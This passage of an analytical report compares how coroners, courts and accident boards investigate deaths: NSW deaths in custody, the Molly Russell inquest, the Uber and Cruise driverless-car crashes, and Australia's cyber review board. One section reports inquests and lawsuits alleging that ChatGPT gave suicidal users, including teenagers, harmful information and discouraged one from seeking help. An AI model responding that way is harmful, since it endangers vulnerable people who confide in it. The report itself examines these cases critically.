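Rejecting a recommendation can be reasonable. If the police are right that their officers already receive the training, repeating it would waste time, and giving that reason at least lets outsiders check the claim. Vague support is harder to assess. Corrective Services supported several recommendations while "determining the most suitable way" to carry them out, which could mean a change is weeks away or nobody has started work on it.

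Corrective Services' reply in Emmett Brown's case is more worrying. The coroner had recommended keeping officers apart after a death, and stopping them from discussing it or watching the footage together before they wrote their reports. Corrective Services supported the second part but had not yet put it into practice. It responded to the first by saying that officers must already write their reports independently and that a prison still needs enough staff to run. Staffing is a real constraint, especially at night. But requiring independent reports doesn't stop officers from talking to each other first, as Hurley and his colleagues on Palm Island did before giving their separate accounts.

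Even the completed changes are mostly to paperwork. The new checklist in Ceniccola's case should ensure that officers hear about the unit's policies when they start work there. The coroner was concerned about whether officers knew how often to check each prisoner, but a completed checklist cannot show whether they do those checks on a busy shift. To find that out, someone would have to compare the required checks with the footage, which is close to what O'Sullivan later recommended at Silverwater.

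A legal duty to reply does not solve this problem. Victoria has one, but Heather Calgaret's family still waited four years for findings on her death. According to SBS, the coroner called for a review of the parole process. Amanda Dunstall, the acting chief executive of the Victorian Aboriginal Legal Service, said there was "no possibility" that the government would properly implement the recommendations, because of its tough approach to crime. This was a prediction, but she has some reason for pessimism, because Victoria has partly reversed the bail reforms that followed Veronica Nelson's inquest.

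### Whether inquests prevent deaths

We cannot settle this by counting deaths. New South Wales recorded more deaths in custody and police operations in 2025 than in any earlier year. Twelve First Nations people died in custody, also a record. But the number of prisoners awaiting trial had risen by 20% in two years, to 6,081.

The Royal Commission recommended removing certain physical hazards that prisoners could use to harm themselves from cells. O'Sullivan wrote that deaths involving these hazards still appeared to be increasing 35 years later, despite further recommendations from coroners in numerous inquests. This is strong evidence that governments have not acted on the advice, but much weaker evidence about whether the advice was good, because most safety measures fail if nobody carries them out.

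To show that an inquest had saved lives, a researcher would need to compare deaths of the same kind before and after a change, and preferably also compare them with deaths in prisons that had not made the change. Deaths from drinking too much water are so rare that several years without one could be luck. Agencies also tend to make some changes before the coroner reports, as the prison did after Tammy's death and as Serco did before the hearing about Kellie's death. A count of accepted recommendations leaves out these early changes, which the agencies may have made because an inquest was coming or may have made anyway.

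The case for inquests as a way of preventing deaths therefore rests mainly on a plausible argument. Coroners regularly find specific, correctable failures, such as missed checks, but no one has yet proven that correcting them has reduced deaths.

### What families have asked for

Outside the court, Tammy's mother, Vicki Shipley, welcomed the recommendations but said that unless the authorities acted there would be "some other family standing here doing exactly the same thing". The hearing itself is also a problem for many families. In *First Nations families failed by Coroners Court*, Neilson (2026) reported in November that a Western Australian court had turned relatives away for wearing shirts showing their loved ones' faces. The family was later told to sit in the second row so as not to "intimidate witnesses".

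It is hard to see how a photograph of the person who died would stop an honest witness from answering, though a coroner must protect witnesses because frightened people give poor evidence. George Newhouse, the director of the National Justice Project, a legal organisation, said he had had many similar experiences. He thought it would be very difficult for one of the oldest kinds of court in the Commonwealth to treat First Nations families in a culturally safe way. He and two colleagues had described other examples in a 2020 report on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people's experience of inquests.

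Some families do get what they hoped for. Almost six years after police in Western Australia shot JC dead, her relative Ms Clarke said the inquest had given her and her family "a lot of healing". According to the National Indigenous Times' *Recommendations from inquest into fatal police shooting of JC*, it mattered to her that the coroner had recognised the failures of the police. But Gregory Merriman's family said in SBS's *'I haven’t healed from it'* that they were still struggling to process their loss after the findings.

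New South Wales has tried to improve how its court treats families. In April 2023 O'Sullivan issued a protocol for First Nations deaths in custody and in police operations. The court's Aboriginal support staff contact the relatives, arrange a meeting and update them every two months unless they want fewer updates. The court must also consult them about arrangements for the inquest, including cultural matters and how they want to take part. The protocol should make it less likely that relatives first learn of the rules when a court officer stops them at the door, but it does not make the inquest quicker.

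The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Submission to the NSW Parliament Select Committee on the coronial jurisdiction* called for larger changes: a separate specialist coroners' court, independent investigations of deaths in custody, and a "therapeutic and restorative role" for the court. A restorative process aims to repair some of the harm to the people affected as well as establish the facts. The statements that Tammy's relatives read at her inquest are a modest example. One of her daughters told the court, "If love could have saved her, she could have lived forever." Such statements give the family a voice without lowering the standard of evidence, but they cannot replace questioning the officers who were on duty.

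The Australian Lawyers Alliance also supports a specialist court and argues that the current mixed structure causes delays, particularly in the regions. This argument is stronger for ordinary deaths than for deaths in custody, which already go to the State Coroner and her deputies. A new court would help with deaths in custody mainly if it came with more coroners, investigators and hearing rooms.

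The government's response to the 2022 parliamentary inquiry disappointed Lindsay McCabe, a Palawa woman who had researched Aboriginal families' experiences of the coronial system. In LSJ's *Response to coronial system recommendations falls short for families*, she said that many people had hoped the inquiry would make the process "less violent" for families, but that the government had given no support. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice published its review of the Coroners Act in December 2023, twenty months after the committee reported.

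Public registers of recommendations are a cheaper reform, and New South Wales and Victoria already have them. One entry in the New South Wales register, the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Inquest into the death of Eve Liza Brown* (2026), concerns a First Nations death that involved a delayed transfer from a country health centre. It lists the coroner's recommendations and marks the health minister's reply as "Awaiting", so anyone can see that the minister has yet to answer.

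The registers would be more useful if an independent body checked, a year or two later, whether agencies had done what they promised. Justice Health does something similar internally through its "Close the Loop Committee", which tracks each coronial recommendation until staff have completed it. Corrective Services and the police could do the same, but families would have more reason to trust the results if the checking did not depend on the agencies the coroner had criticised.

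## Molly Russell and later deaths after chatbot use

Coroners in New South Wales can easily get evidence from the state's prisons and police. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, had a harder task after Molly Russell died at home on 21 November 2017, aged 14, because American social media companies held much of the evidence about her last months. The inquest took almost five years to finish, and much of the delay came from trying to get data from Meta, which owns Instagram.

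In England and Wales, a coroner must investigate any death that appears to be violent or unnatural, wherever it happened, and this usually leads to an inquest. Molly's family therefore had to argue for access to the evidence but not for the inquest itself.

### Getting the data

In Varney (2022), *A family's battle against the tech giants*, the family's solicitor says that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, provided its data promptly and all at once. The family could see each image, when Molly had looked at it, and whether she had saved it, enlarged it or only paused on it.

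Meta's first batch of data arrived the night before a court hearing in late September 2020 and covered only the Instagram posts that Molly had liked, saved or shared. At another hearing in February 2021, the family's barrister, Oliver Sanders, complained of "enormous" spreadsheets with links to private or deactivated profiles, and of redacted content. According to *Pre-inquest reviews into the death of Molly Russell*, published by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, Meta was willing to discuss the access problem but not what other data it might have.

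On 18 February 2022, Walker ordered Meta to provide information on what its algorithms had shown Molly, or how they had selected what to promote to her. He also wanted the company's research, and posts from private accounts that she had saved or liked. Meta had earlier argued that data protection law prevented it from handing over this material, but it now provided it with redactions, Leigh Day reported. The new material was equivalent to 36,000 pages.

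Meta's evidence arrived 12 working days before the inquest was due to start in early April. The family's lawyers could not read it in time, so Walker postponed the hearing until September. Ian Russell said in The Independent's *Molly Russell’s father slams Facebook’s ‘shameful’ evidence ‘dump’ after inquest delay* that the coroner had asked for the data about two years earlier. On the evening of 23 August, Meta disclosed more than 1,200 further posts, including some of the most distressing videos that the court later saw.

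Meta had a legitimate reason to be careful with other people's private posts, which might explain the redactions but not why so much material arrived just before a hearing, or why Meta could provide in 2022 what it had previously said it could not.

Meta and Pinterest also asked for their executives to testify by video link from the United States. Walker ordered them to attend in person, according to 1COR's *Coroner in Molly Russell inquest rules that Meta and Pinterest must send* (2022), a report by a London barristers' chambers. Both companies complied, although an English coroner probably could not have forced an American executive to travel to England.

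### What the court heard

In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. That is about one post in eight, or 11 or 12 such posts a day. Varney found them mixed in with posts about celebrities, music and food, with no warning screens. Pinterest sent Molly emails recommending similar material, including one headed "10 depression pins you might like".

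Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, apologised for some of the content and conceded several posts broke Instagram's rules. But she defended other posts that the family thought encouraged suicide or self-harm, saying it was "safe for people to be able to express themselves" and that such posts were often a cry for help.

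Her argument has some force for the person who writes a post, since friends may see it and offer help. It is much weaker for a depressed 14-year-old who sees hundreds of such posts from strangers. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who gave expert evidence, thought the material had probably put Molly at risk. He said it would have made her feel more hopeless, according to *Molly’s Inquest*, the Molly Rose Foundation's daily account of the hearing.

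### What the conclusion means

On 30 September 2022, Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He did not use the standard short conclusion of suicide. Explaining his reasoning two weeks later, he wrote that the online material had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way" (Walker, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*).

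"More than minimal" is a low threshold. The contribution must be more than trivial, but the content need not have been the main cause, and Walker did not have to find that Molly would have lived without it. He described her as already ill with depression and vulnerable because of her age, but found it more likely than not that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death. Australian coroners use the same standard of proof.

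The family said technology companies had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". This goes further than the coroner's conclusion, because English coroners, like Australian ones, cannot decide civil liability. A court hearing a negligence claim would also have to decide whether the companies owed Molly a duty of care and breached it.

### What Walker could and could not establish about the algorithms

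Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had, in some circumstances, led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. His report describes no test of the software that chose this material, and he did not need one to make the finding. Pinterest's records showed what she had seen and when, and its emails showed that it had recommended depressive material to her. The companies' witnesses could also be questioned about how their systems worked.

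An algorithm's output can therefore be enough to show that a company's system delivered harmful material, but it is much less useful for working out how far the system, rather than the user, was responsible. A depressed girl may search for dark posts or linger on them, and a system designed to show people what interests them may then show her more. She may become more depressed and linger longer. Walker could not say how much of the material Molly would have found anyway, or whether an Instagram feed in date order would have shown her less of it.

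The Instagram records were also incomplete, because Meta never provided the posts that Molly viewed without liking, saving or sharing them. The figure of one in eight therefore covers only the posts she reacted to, and the proportion among all the posts she saw could have been higher or lower.

### The prevention report and the companies' replies

An English coroner who believes that action could prevent future deaths must report this to whoever has the power to act. Walker sent his report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter on 13 October 2022. They had 56 days to set out what they would do and by when, or to explain why they would do nothing. This duty to reply covers private companies, which the New South Wales memorandum does not.

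Walker's six concerns were mostly about children using the same platforms as adults. The platforms did not check ages at sign-up, for example, and parents could not see or control what their children viewed. He was also concerned about platforms using algorithms to provide content together with advertisements. He recommended that the government consider new laws, an independent regulator and the retention of material viewed by children.

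Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) mostly describes features that Instagram already had. New accounts for under-18s in the UK were private by default, and new users under 16 started on a stricter setting for sensitive content. Meta did not offer separate platforms for adults and teenagers. It defended using algorithms to rank content as "almost ubiquitous on the modern internet".

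In *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest committed to taking five steps by the end of 2023. It planned to limit the depressive content that reached teenagers, remove jokes and artwork that referred to self-harm, and have an outside company test its progress. But it confirmed that teenagers could see the same content as adults, apart from targeted advertising. Twitter received an extension and replied in February 2023 (Twitter, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell*, 2023).

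Ian Russell called the replies "underwhelming and unsurprising", as LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths ‘underwhelming’* (2023) reported. This seems fair to Meta but a little harsh on Pinterest, whose promises had a deadline and were specific enough to check.

### New laws on access to data

Parliament has since given coroners another way to get a child's data. Under section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a coroner can send a notice to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which can then demand the information from the company. The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding social media use* explains that this can include everything the child encountered, how it reached them, and whether they paused on it. Such a demand would therefore cover the posts that Molly only viewed, as well as the role of the algorithms.

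Ofcom can take enforcement action against a company that ignores its demand. It can also help a coroner request usable information, such as a description of how a recommendation system works instead of its computer code. Coroners made little use of the power at first. By November 2024, Ofcom had received four requests, all from the same investigation.

A power to demand data is useless if the company has already deleted it. Since 30 September 2025, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required Ofcom to order companies to preserve a dead child's data when a coroner asks, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*. The company must keep the data for a year, and the coroner can extend this repeatedly. But the coroner has to name the services that may be relevant, the family may not know which ones the child used, and some companies delete data very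 quickly.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to make the process more automatic. A coroner in England or Wales will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of anyone aged 5 to 17. This duty won't apply if the death does not require an investigation or if the coroner is satisfied that the child's internet use is irrelevant. The Act will also shorten the initial preservation period to six months in these cases, so a coroner running a long inquest would need to remember to renew it several times. By July 2026, only a minor technical part of these changes was in force.

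During the House of Lords debate in March 2026, one member objected that the exception for irrelevant data was "too broad" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), but the exception remains in the Act. The objection is sound, because a coroner may know little in the first five days about what a child was doing online. It would be safer to preserve the data in every unexplained or self-inflicted death and let the coroner decide later whether to ask for it.

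Even when data is preserved, foreign law may prevent a coroner from obtaining it. Leo Barber died in November 2023, aged 16. Edmund Gritt, a coroner in south London, found that an online forum Leo had used contributed to his death. Gritt used the section 101 procedure to seek evidence about Leo's online activity from Google, but received none. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025) records that Google said its American company held the data and US law prohibited it from complying. He did not decide whether this was correct.

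The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents gave them his likely usernames and passwords. Without these, Gritt wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". The Online Safety Act applies to companies based outside the UK, but that may not help a coroner if the law in a company's own country forbids the company to answer. The section 101 power also covers only children's deaths, so a coroner investigating an adult's death has to rely on more general powers.

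### English inquests that mention ChatGPT

Chatbots raise the same problem of access. But while Walker had to reconstruct Molly's experience from thousands of separate posts, a chatbot conversation is a continuous record of what the person wrote and how the system replied. A copy is often available through the person's own phone or account.

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. In March 2026, a detective told his inquest in Winchester that police had found that Luca had asked ChatGPT about suicide hours before his death and that it had given him harmful information. His parents had not known he was struggling, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026). Because the police had the exchange, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, did not have to depend on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to learn what it said.

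Wilkinson noted that ChatGPT seemed to respond with some concern, but "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was worried about the effect of AI but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so much. A prevention report would have asked OpenAI to explain publicly what it intended to do, although no coroner can order the company to redesign its product. Meta, Pinterest and Twitter had all answered Walker's report through their European companies.

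Wilkinson's remarks are also weaker evidence than Walker's conclusion about Molly. Wilkinson expressed concern about a chatbot's replies, whereas Walker formally found that online content had contributed to her death.

In another case, the evidence included messages to a chatbot but no clear link between them and the death. Charlotte Leader was 23 when she died in Bolton, and the last recorded messages on her phone, from July 2024, were to ChatGPT, asking for help. A pathologist could not determine why she died, and the coroner reached an open conclusion, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. Police found that she had no other contacts. Her messages may be better evidence of her isolation than of anything the chatbot did.

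Both cases reached a public hearing because English law requires an inquest into such deaths. In New South Wales, a coroner who was satisfied about the cause and manner of a death like Luca's could decide not to hold an inquest.

It is less clear whether the new data laws will help English coroners obtain chatbot logs. The 2026 Act is set to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). That would not necessarily let Ofcom collect the logs for an inquest, because section 101 of the Online Safety Act applies only to services that the Act regulates for that purpose.

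### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the United States, the best-known accounts of deaths after chatbot use come from lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could quote them without a court order.

The complaint describes months of exchanges. 404 Media's *ChatGPT encouraged suicidal teen not to seek help, lawsuit claims* reported that Adam began in early 2024 by discussing his interests and chemistry homework, then told the chatbot that he felt "no emotion whatsoever" after the deaths of his dog and grandmother. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) reported his parents' allegation that ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide. They also allege that it discouraged him from seeking help.

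OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it argued that the complaint used selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the rest of the conversation shows, and whether any of it caused his death, than about whether the quoted messages exist.

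OpenAI's objection is reasonable in principle, since a few lines quoted from months of conversation can mislead. But outsiders cannot check it while the full transcripts are sealed. A coroner at an inquest could read them in full and publish findings on the disputed passages without releasing the most private or dangerous material.

Other cases involve adults. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend (Chatterjee, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). Her family could learn what she had said only by reading the conversations. Austin Gordon died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT (Cole, *Tell Everyone*, 2026), and his death has also led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A British coroner could not use section 101 in either case, because both were adults.

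On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Several US states had already subpoenaed the company in an investigation into user safety, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced a feature that would let adults nominate a trusted contact. It also has staff who read disturbing conversations, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes them as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume.

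### Allegations and findings

The Raines' allegations may turn out to be correct, but they do not yet have the same weight as Walker's conclusion about Molly. A complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, and its lawyers choose the passages that help their client. A coroner is independent and makes a finding after hearing from the family, the company and expert witnesses.

A lawsuit can still produce better evidence than an inquest. An American court can order an American company to hand over the conversations, internal emails and safety tests, and the company cannot avoid this by saying its data is overseas. But the case depends on a family being willing and able to sue. If the family accepts a settlement, the evidence may never become public and no judge will decide what part the chatbot played.

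## The Uber and Cruise crashes and standing accident investigators

Transport accidents often lead to another kind of inquiry, a no-blame investigation, in which permanent technical staff look for causes and safety lessons and leave fault to the courts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency established in 1967, conducts these investigations in the United States. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, NTSB investigators could trace almost step by step what the car's software had done in the six seconds before the crash.

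### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software then classified each object and predicted its path.

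The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
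| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
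| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked only after the impact.

Two features of the software explain most of the delay. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her walking across the road. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, and it did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

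Uber's emergency braking rules then made things worse. To prevent the car from braking violently at false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before any hard braking, without alerting the operator. The software also had a fixed limit on how hard it could brake. At that limit, a car travelling at 43 mph needs roughly 27 metres to stop, and this one had about 22 metres left. If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

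The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, tested a standard car of the same model on a track, the car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

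### Checking the operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's logs showed she had not touched it. Police obtained records from video-streaming companies, which showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Footage from a camera inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes.

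Investigators could check the safety driver's account against records she did not control, but they had fewer ways to check Uber's, because the company supplied the driving data itself. The Volvo's separate recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements, but not how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Uber would have had little reason to invent such a damaging sequence of classifications, so the data is probably reliable, but another company might hand over less data or edit it.

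Uber's logs recorded a label and a predicted path for every object, so investigators could also see much of why the software acted as it did, which they could not see from a chatbot's logs.

### Uber's part in the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed, because the company assessed risks poorly, supervised operators weakly and did too little to prevent "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

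Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The cameras inside the cars could have shown whether operators working alone were paying attention, but supervisors seldom checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

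Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks and trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but it deployed software that did not account for such pedestrians.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed in front of an approaching car, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

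Although the NTSB does not assign blame, listing the operator's failure first comes close to doing so. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber could have prevented the crash even with a distracted operator, for example by leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, so there is a good argument for listing the company's decisions first. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

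The NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, much sooner than New South Wales coroners usually finish an inquest into a death in custody. Its investigators also raised safety problems with Uber during the investigation. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car, kept the Volvo's own braking system switched on and changed its software to expect people to cross the road anywhere. Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have prevented the crash, although its engineers wrote it knowing what had gone wrong.

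The report contains six non-binding recommendations. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The NTSB wanted it to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. These were voluntary at the time. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, had already criticised the regulator in a statement attached to the report, urging it to "put safety first and technology advancement second". A regulator that had investigated the crash would have been much less likely to publish such criticism of itself.

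### How the NTSB gets its evidence

Federal law lets NTSB investigators inspect vehicles, wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena documents and testimony. But it gets much of its technical evidence through the party system, in which it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to join the investigation and supply technical experts. In Tempe the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department.

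Working with a company's engineers gives NTSB investigators quick access to people who understand the system. But those engineers work for a company that may be at fault, much as the detectives on Palm Island were colleagues of the officer under suspicion. The NTSB reduces the risk of bias by directing the work and writing the analysis itself. It also bars lawyers and insurers from representing the parties, which keeps the discussion technical but leaves victims' families without the role they have at an inquest. Herzberg's relatives could not question Uber's engineers the way Molly Russell's family questioned Meta's executive.

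Parties must not release information about the investigation without the NTSB's approval. This prevents a company from publishing only the facts that help it. In 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of another fatal crash for releasing information too early. A company removed as a party loses its place in the investigation but must still answer subpoenas. When the investigation ends, the NTSB normally publishes its report and a large file of supporting evidence.

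US law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil case for damages. Engineers can therefore discuss a design mistake without worrying that a claimant's lawyer will read the board's conclusion to a jury. However, a family can still sue and prove the same facts with other evidence, and the ban does not mention criminal trials. An Australian self-incrimination certificate protects a witness's own answers rather than the investigator's conclusions.

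### Which accidents it must investigate

The NTSB must by law investigate civil aircraft accidents and some serious accidents involving trains, ships and pipelines. It can choose which road crashes to investigate, in cooperation with the state concerned. It therefore did not have to investigate Herzberg's death, whereas New South Wales requires an inquest into a death in a prison cell.

Investigating every road death in this much detail would be impractical. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018. Choosing a few crashes lets the board concentrate on new dangers, and a driverless car killing a pedestrian was an obvious candidate. But a less famous case may get no independent investigation. Anyone proposing a similar board for AI would have to decide whether any incidents should trigger an automatic inquiry.

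### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped briefly and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the taxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. The taxi then dragged her because its software wrongly registered a side collision. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its digital map, the software did not accept this as a place to stop.

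Cruise (2024) released this analysis, with parts blacked out to protect business information, and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. An engineer had messaged colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials later that day. But senior managers were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first collision. They gave journalists a video that ended before the taxi hit the woman, and did not correct the public account after seeing the full recording.

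Cruise planned to play regulators the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Its employees did not mention the dragging to NHTSA, and a technical fault prevented that part of the video from playing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise then left the dragging out of the written report due within a day and did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video on 3 October, so the regulator had the evidence without an honest description of it.

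The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging only from another government agency. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video at their meeting with the department. Quinn Emanuel thought they had at least tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which version of the video they used. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA had by then opened an investigation covering 594 Cruise vehicles.

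The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise made the admission in a settlement to avoid prosecution, and no court tested the evidence. Even so, the admission is a good reason not to rely on an inquiry that a company commissions into itself, however thorough.

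| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement with annual safety reports |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of the driverless permit |

*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) covers the NHTSA fine, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* covers the California commission's fine. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors owned. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more, because it stopped the driverless service in its home city.

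The two cases differ mainly in who examined the evidence. NTSB investigators analyzed Uber's data themselves and asked the company for more. The officials dealing with Cruise initially relied on its employees' account, which left out the most important fact.

Uber later sold its self-driving division, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, but companies must still report crashes under an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. A June 2025 amendment gave them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time may make the first report more accurate, but NHTSA has to wait longer for a written account. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. The NTSB decides separately whether to investigate a crash, so a company's report does not guarantee that an independent investigator will examine the data.

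### Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board

Australia has created a no-blame body for computer security, the Cyber Incident Review Board. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025* (2025) describe it as an independent advisory body that reviews significant cyber security incidents. The board makes recommendations to government and industry to help prevent similar incidents or limit the damage.

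According to the Department of Home Affairs' page *The Cyber Incident Review Board*, the Minister for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an affected organisation or a board member can refer an incident to the board in writing. Because its members can refer incidents, the board does not have to wait for the government or a company to ask. But it is not required to review any incident, however serious, and a person whose medical records were stolen cannot refer one. The board also has to wait until the organisations involved have finished responding to the incident. This prevents it from interfering with the emergency response, but may leave the organisations holding the evidence for months.

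The board's powers to obtain evidence are weaker than a coroner's. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, the chair can ask for information and can order an organisation involved in the incident to produce documents if it does not provide what was asked for. The board cannot compel anyone to testify. If it had investigated Cruise, it could have demanded the engineer's message about the dragging but could not have made managers explain why they had not told regulators.

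Each review panel consists of the chair, at least one standing member and at least one outside expert. The experts must hold a security clearance or be eligible for one, which makes sense for sensitive cases but reduces the number of people available. Staff from the Department of Home Affairs run the board's secretariat, which would be awkward if an incident involved the department's own systems.

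The Australian board leaves out of its published reports any personal or classified information and anything that could harm national security, defence or foreign relations. It also does not determine who was responsible for an incident. The NTSB does not decide legal liability either, but it still named Uber's failures and explained how they contributed to Herzberg's death. If the board interprets its limit on determining responsibility strictly, its reports could be much vaguer than the NTSB's.

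The Department of Home Affairs' *Status of Horizon 1 Initiatives* (2025) listed the board as "delivered" by 30 June 2025 because parliament had passed the Act that provided for it. The government did not announce the chair, Narelle Devine, and the six standing members until 1 May 2026. At the start of December 2026, the department's page listed no completed review, so there was still no published report from which to judge how candid the board would be.

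## The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

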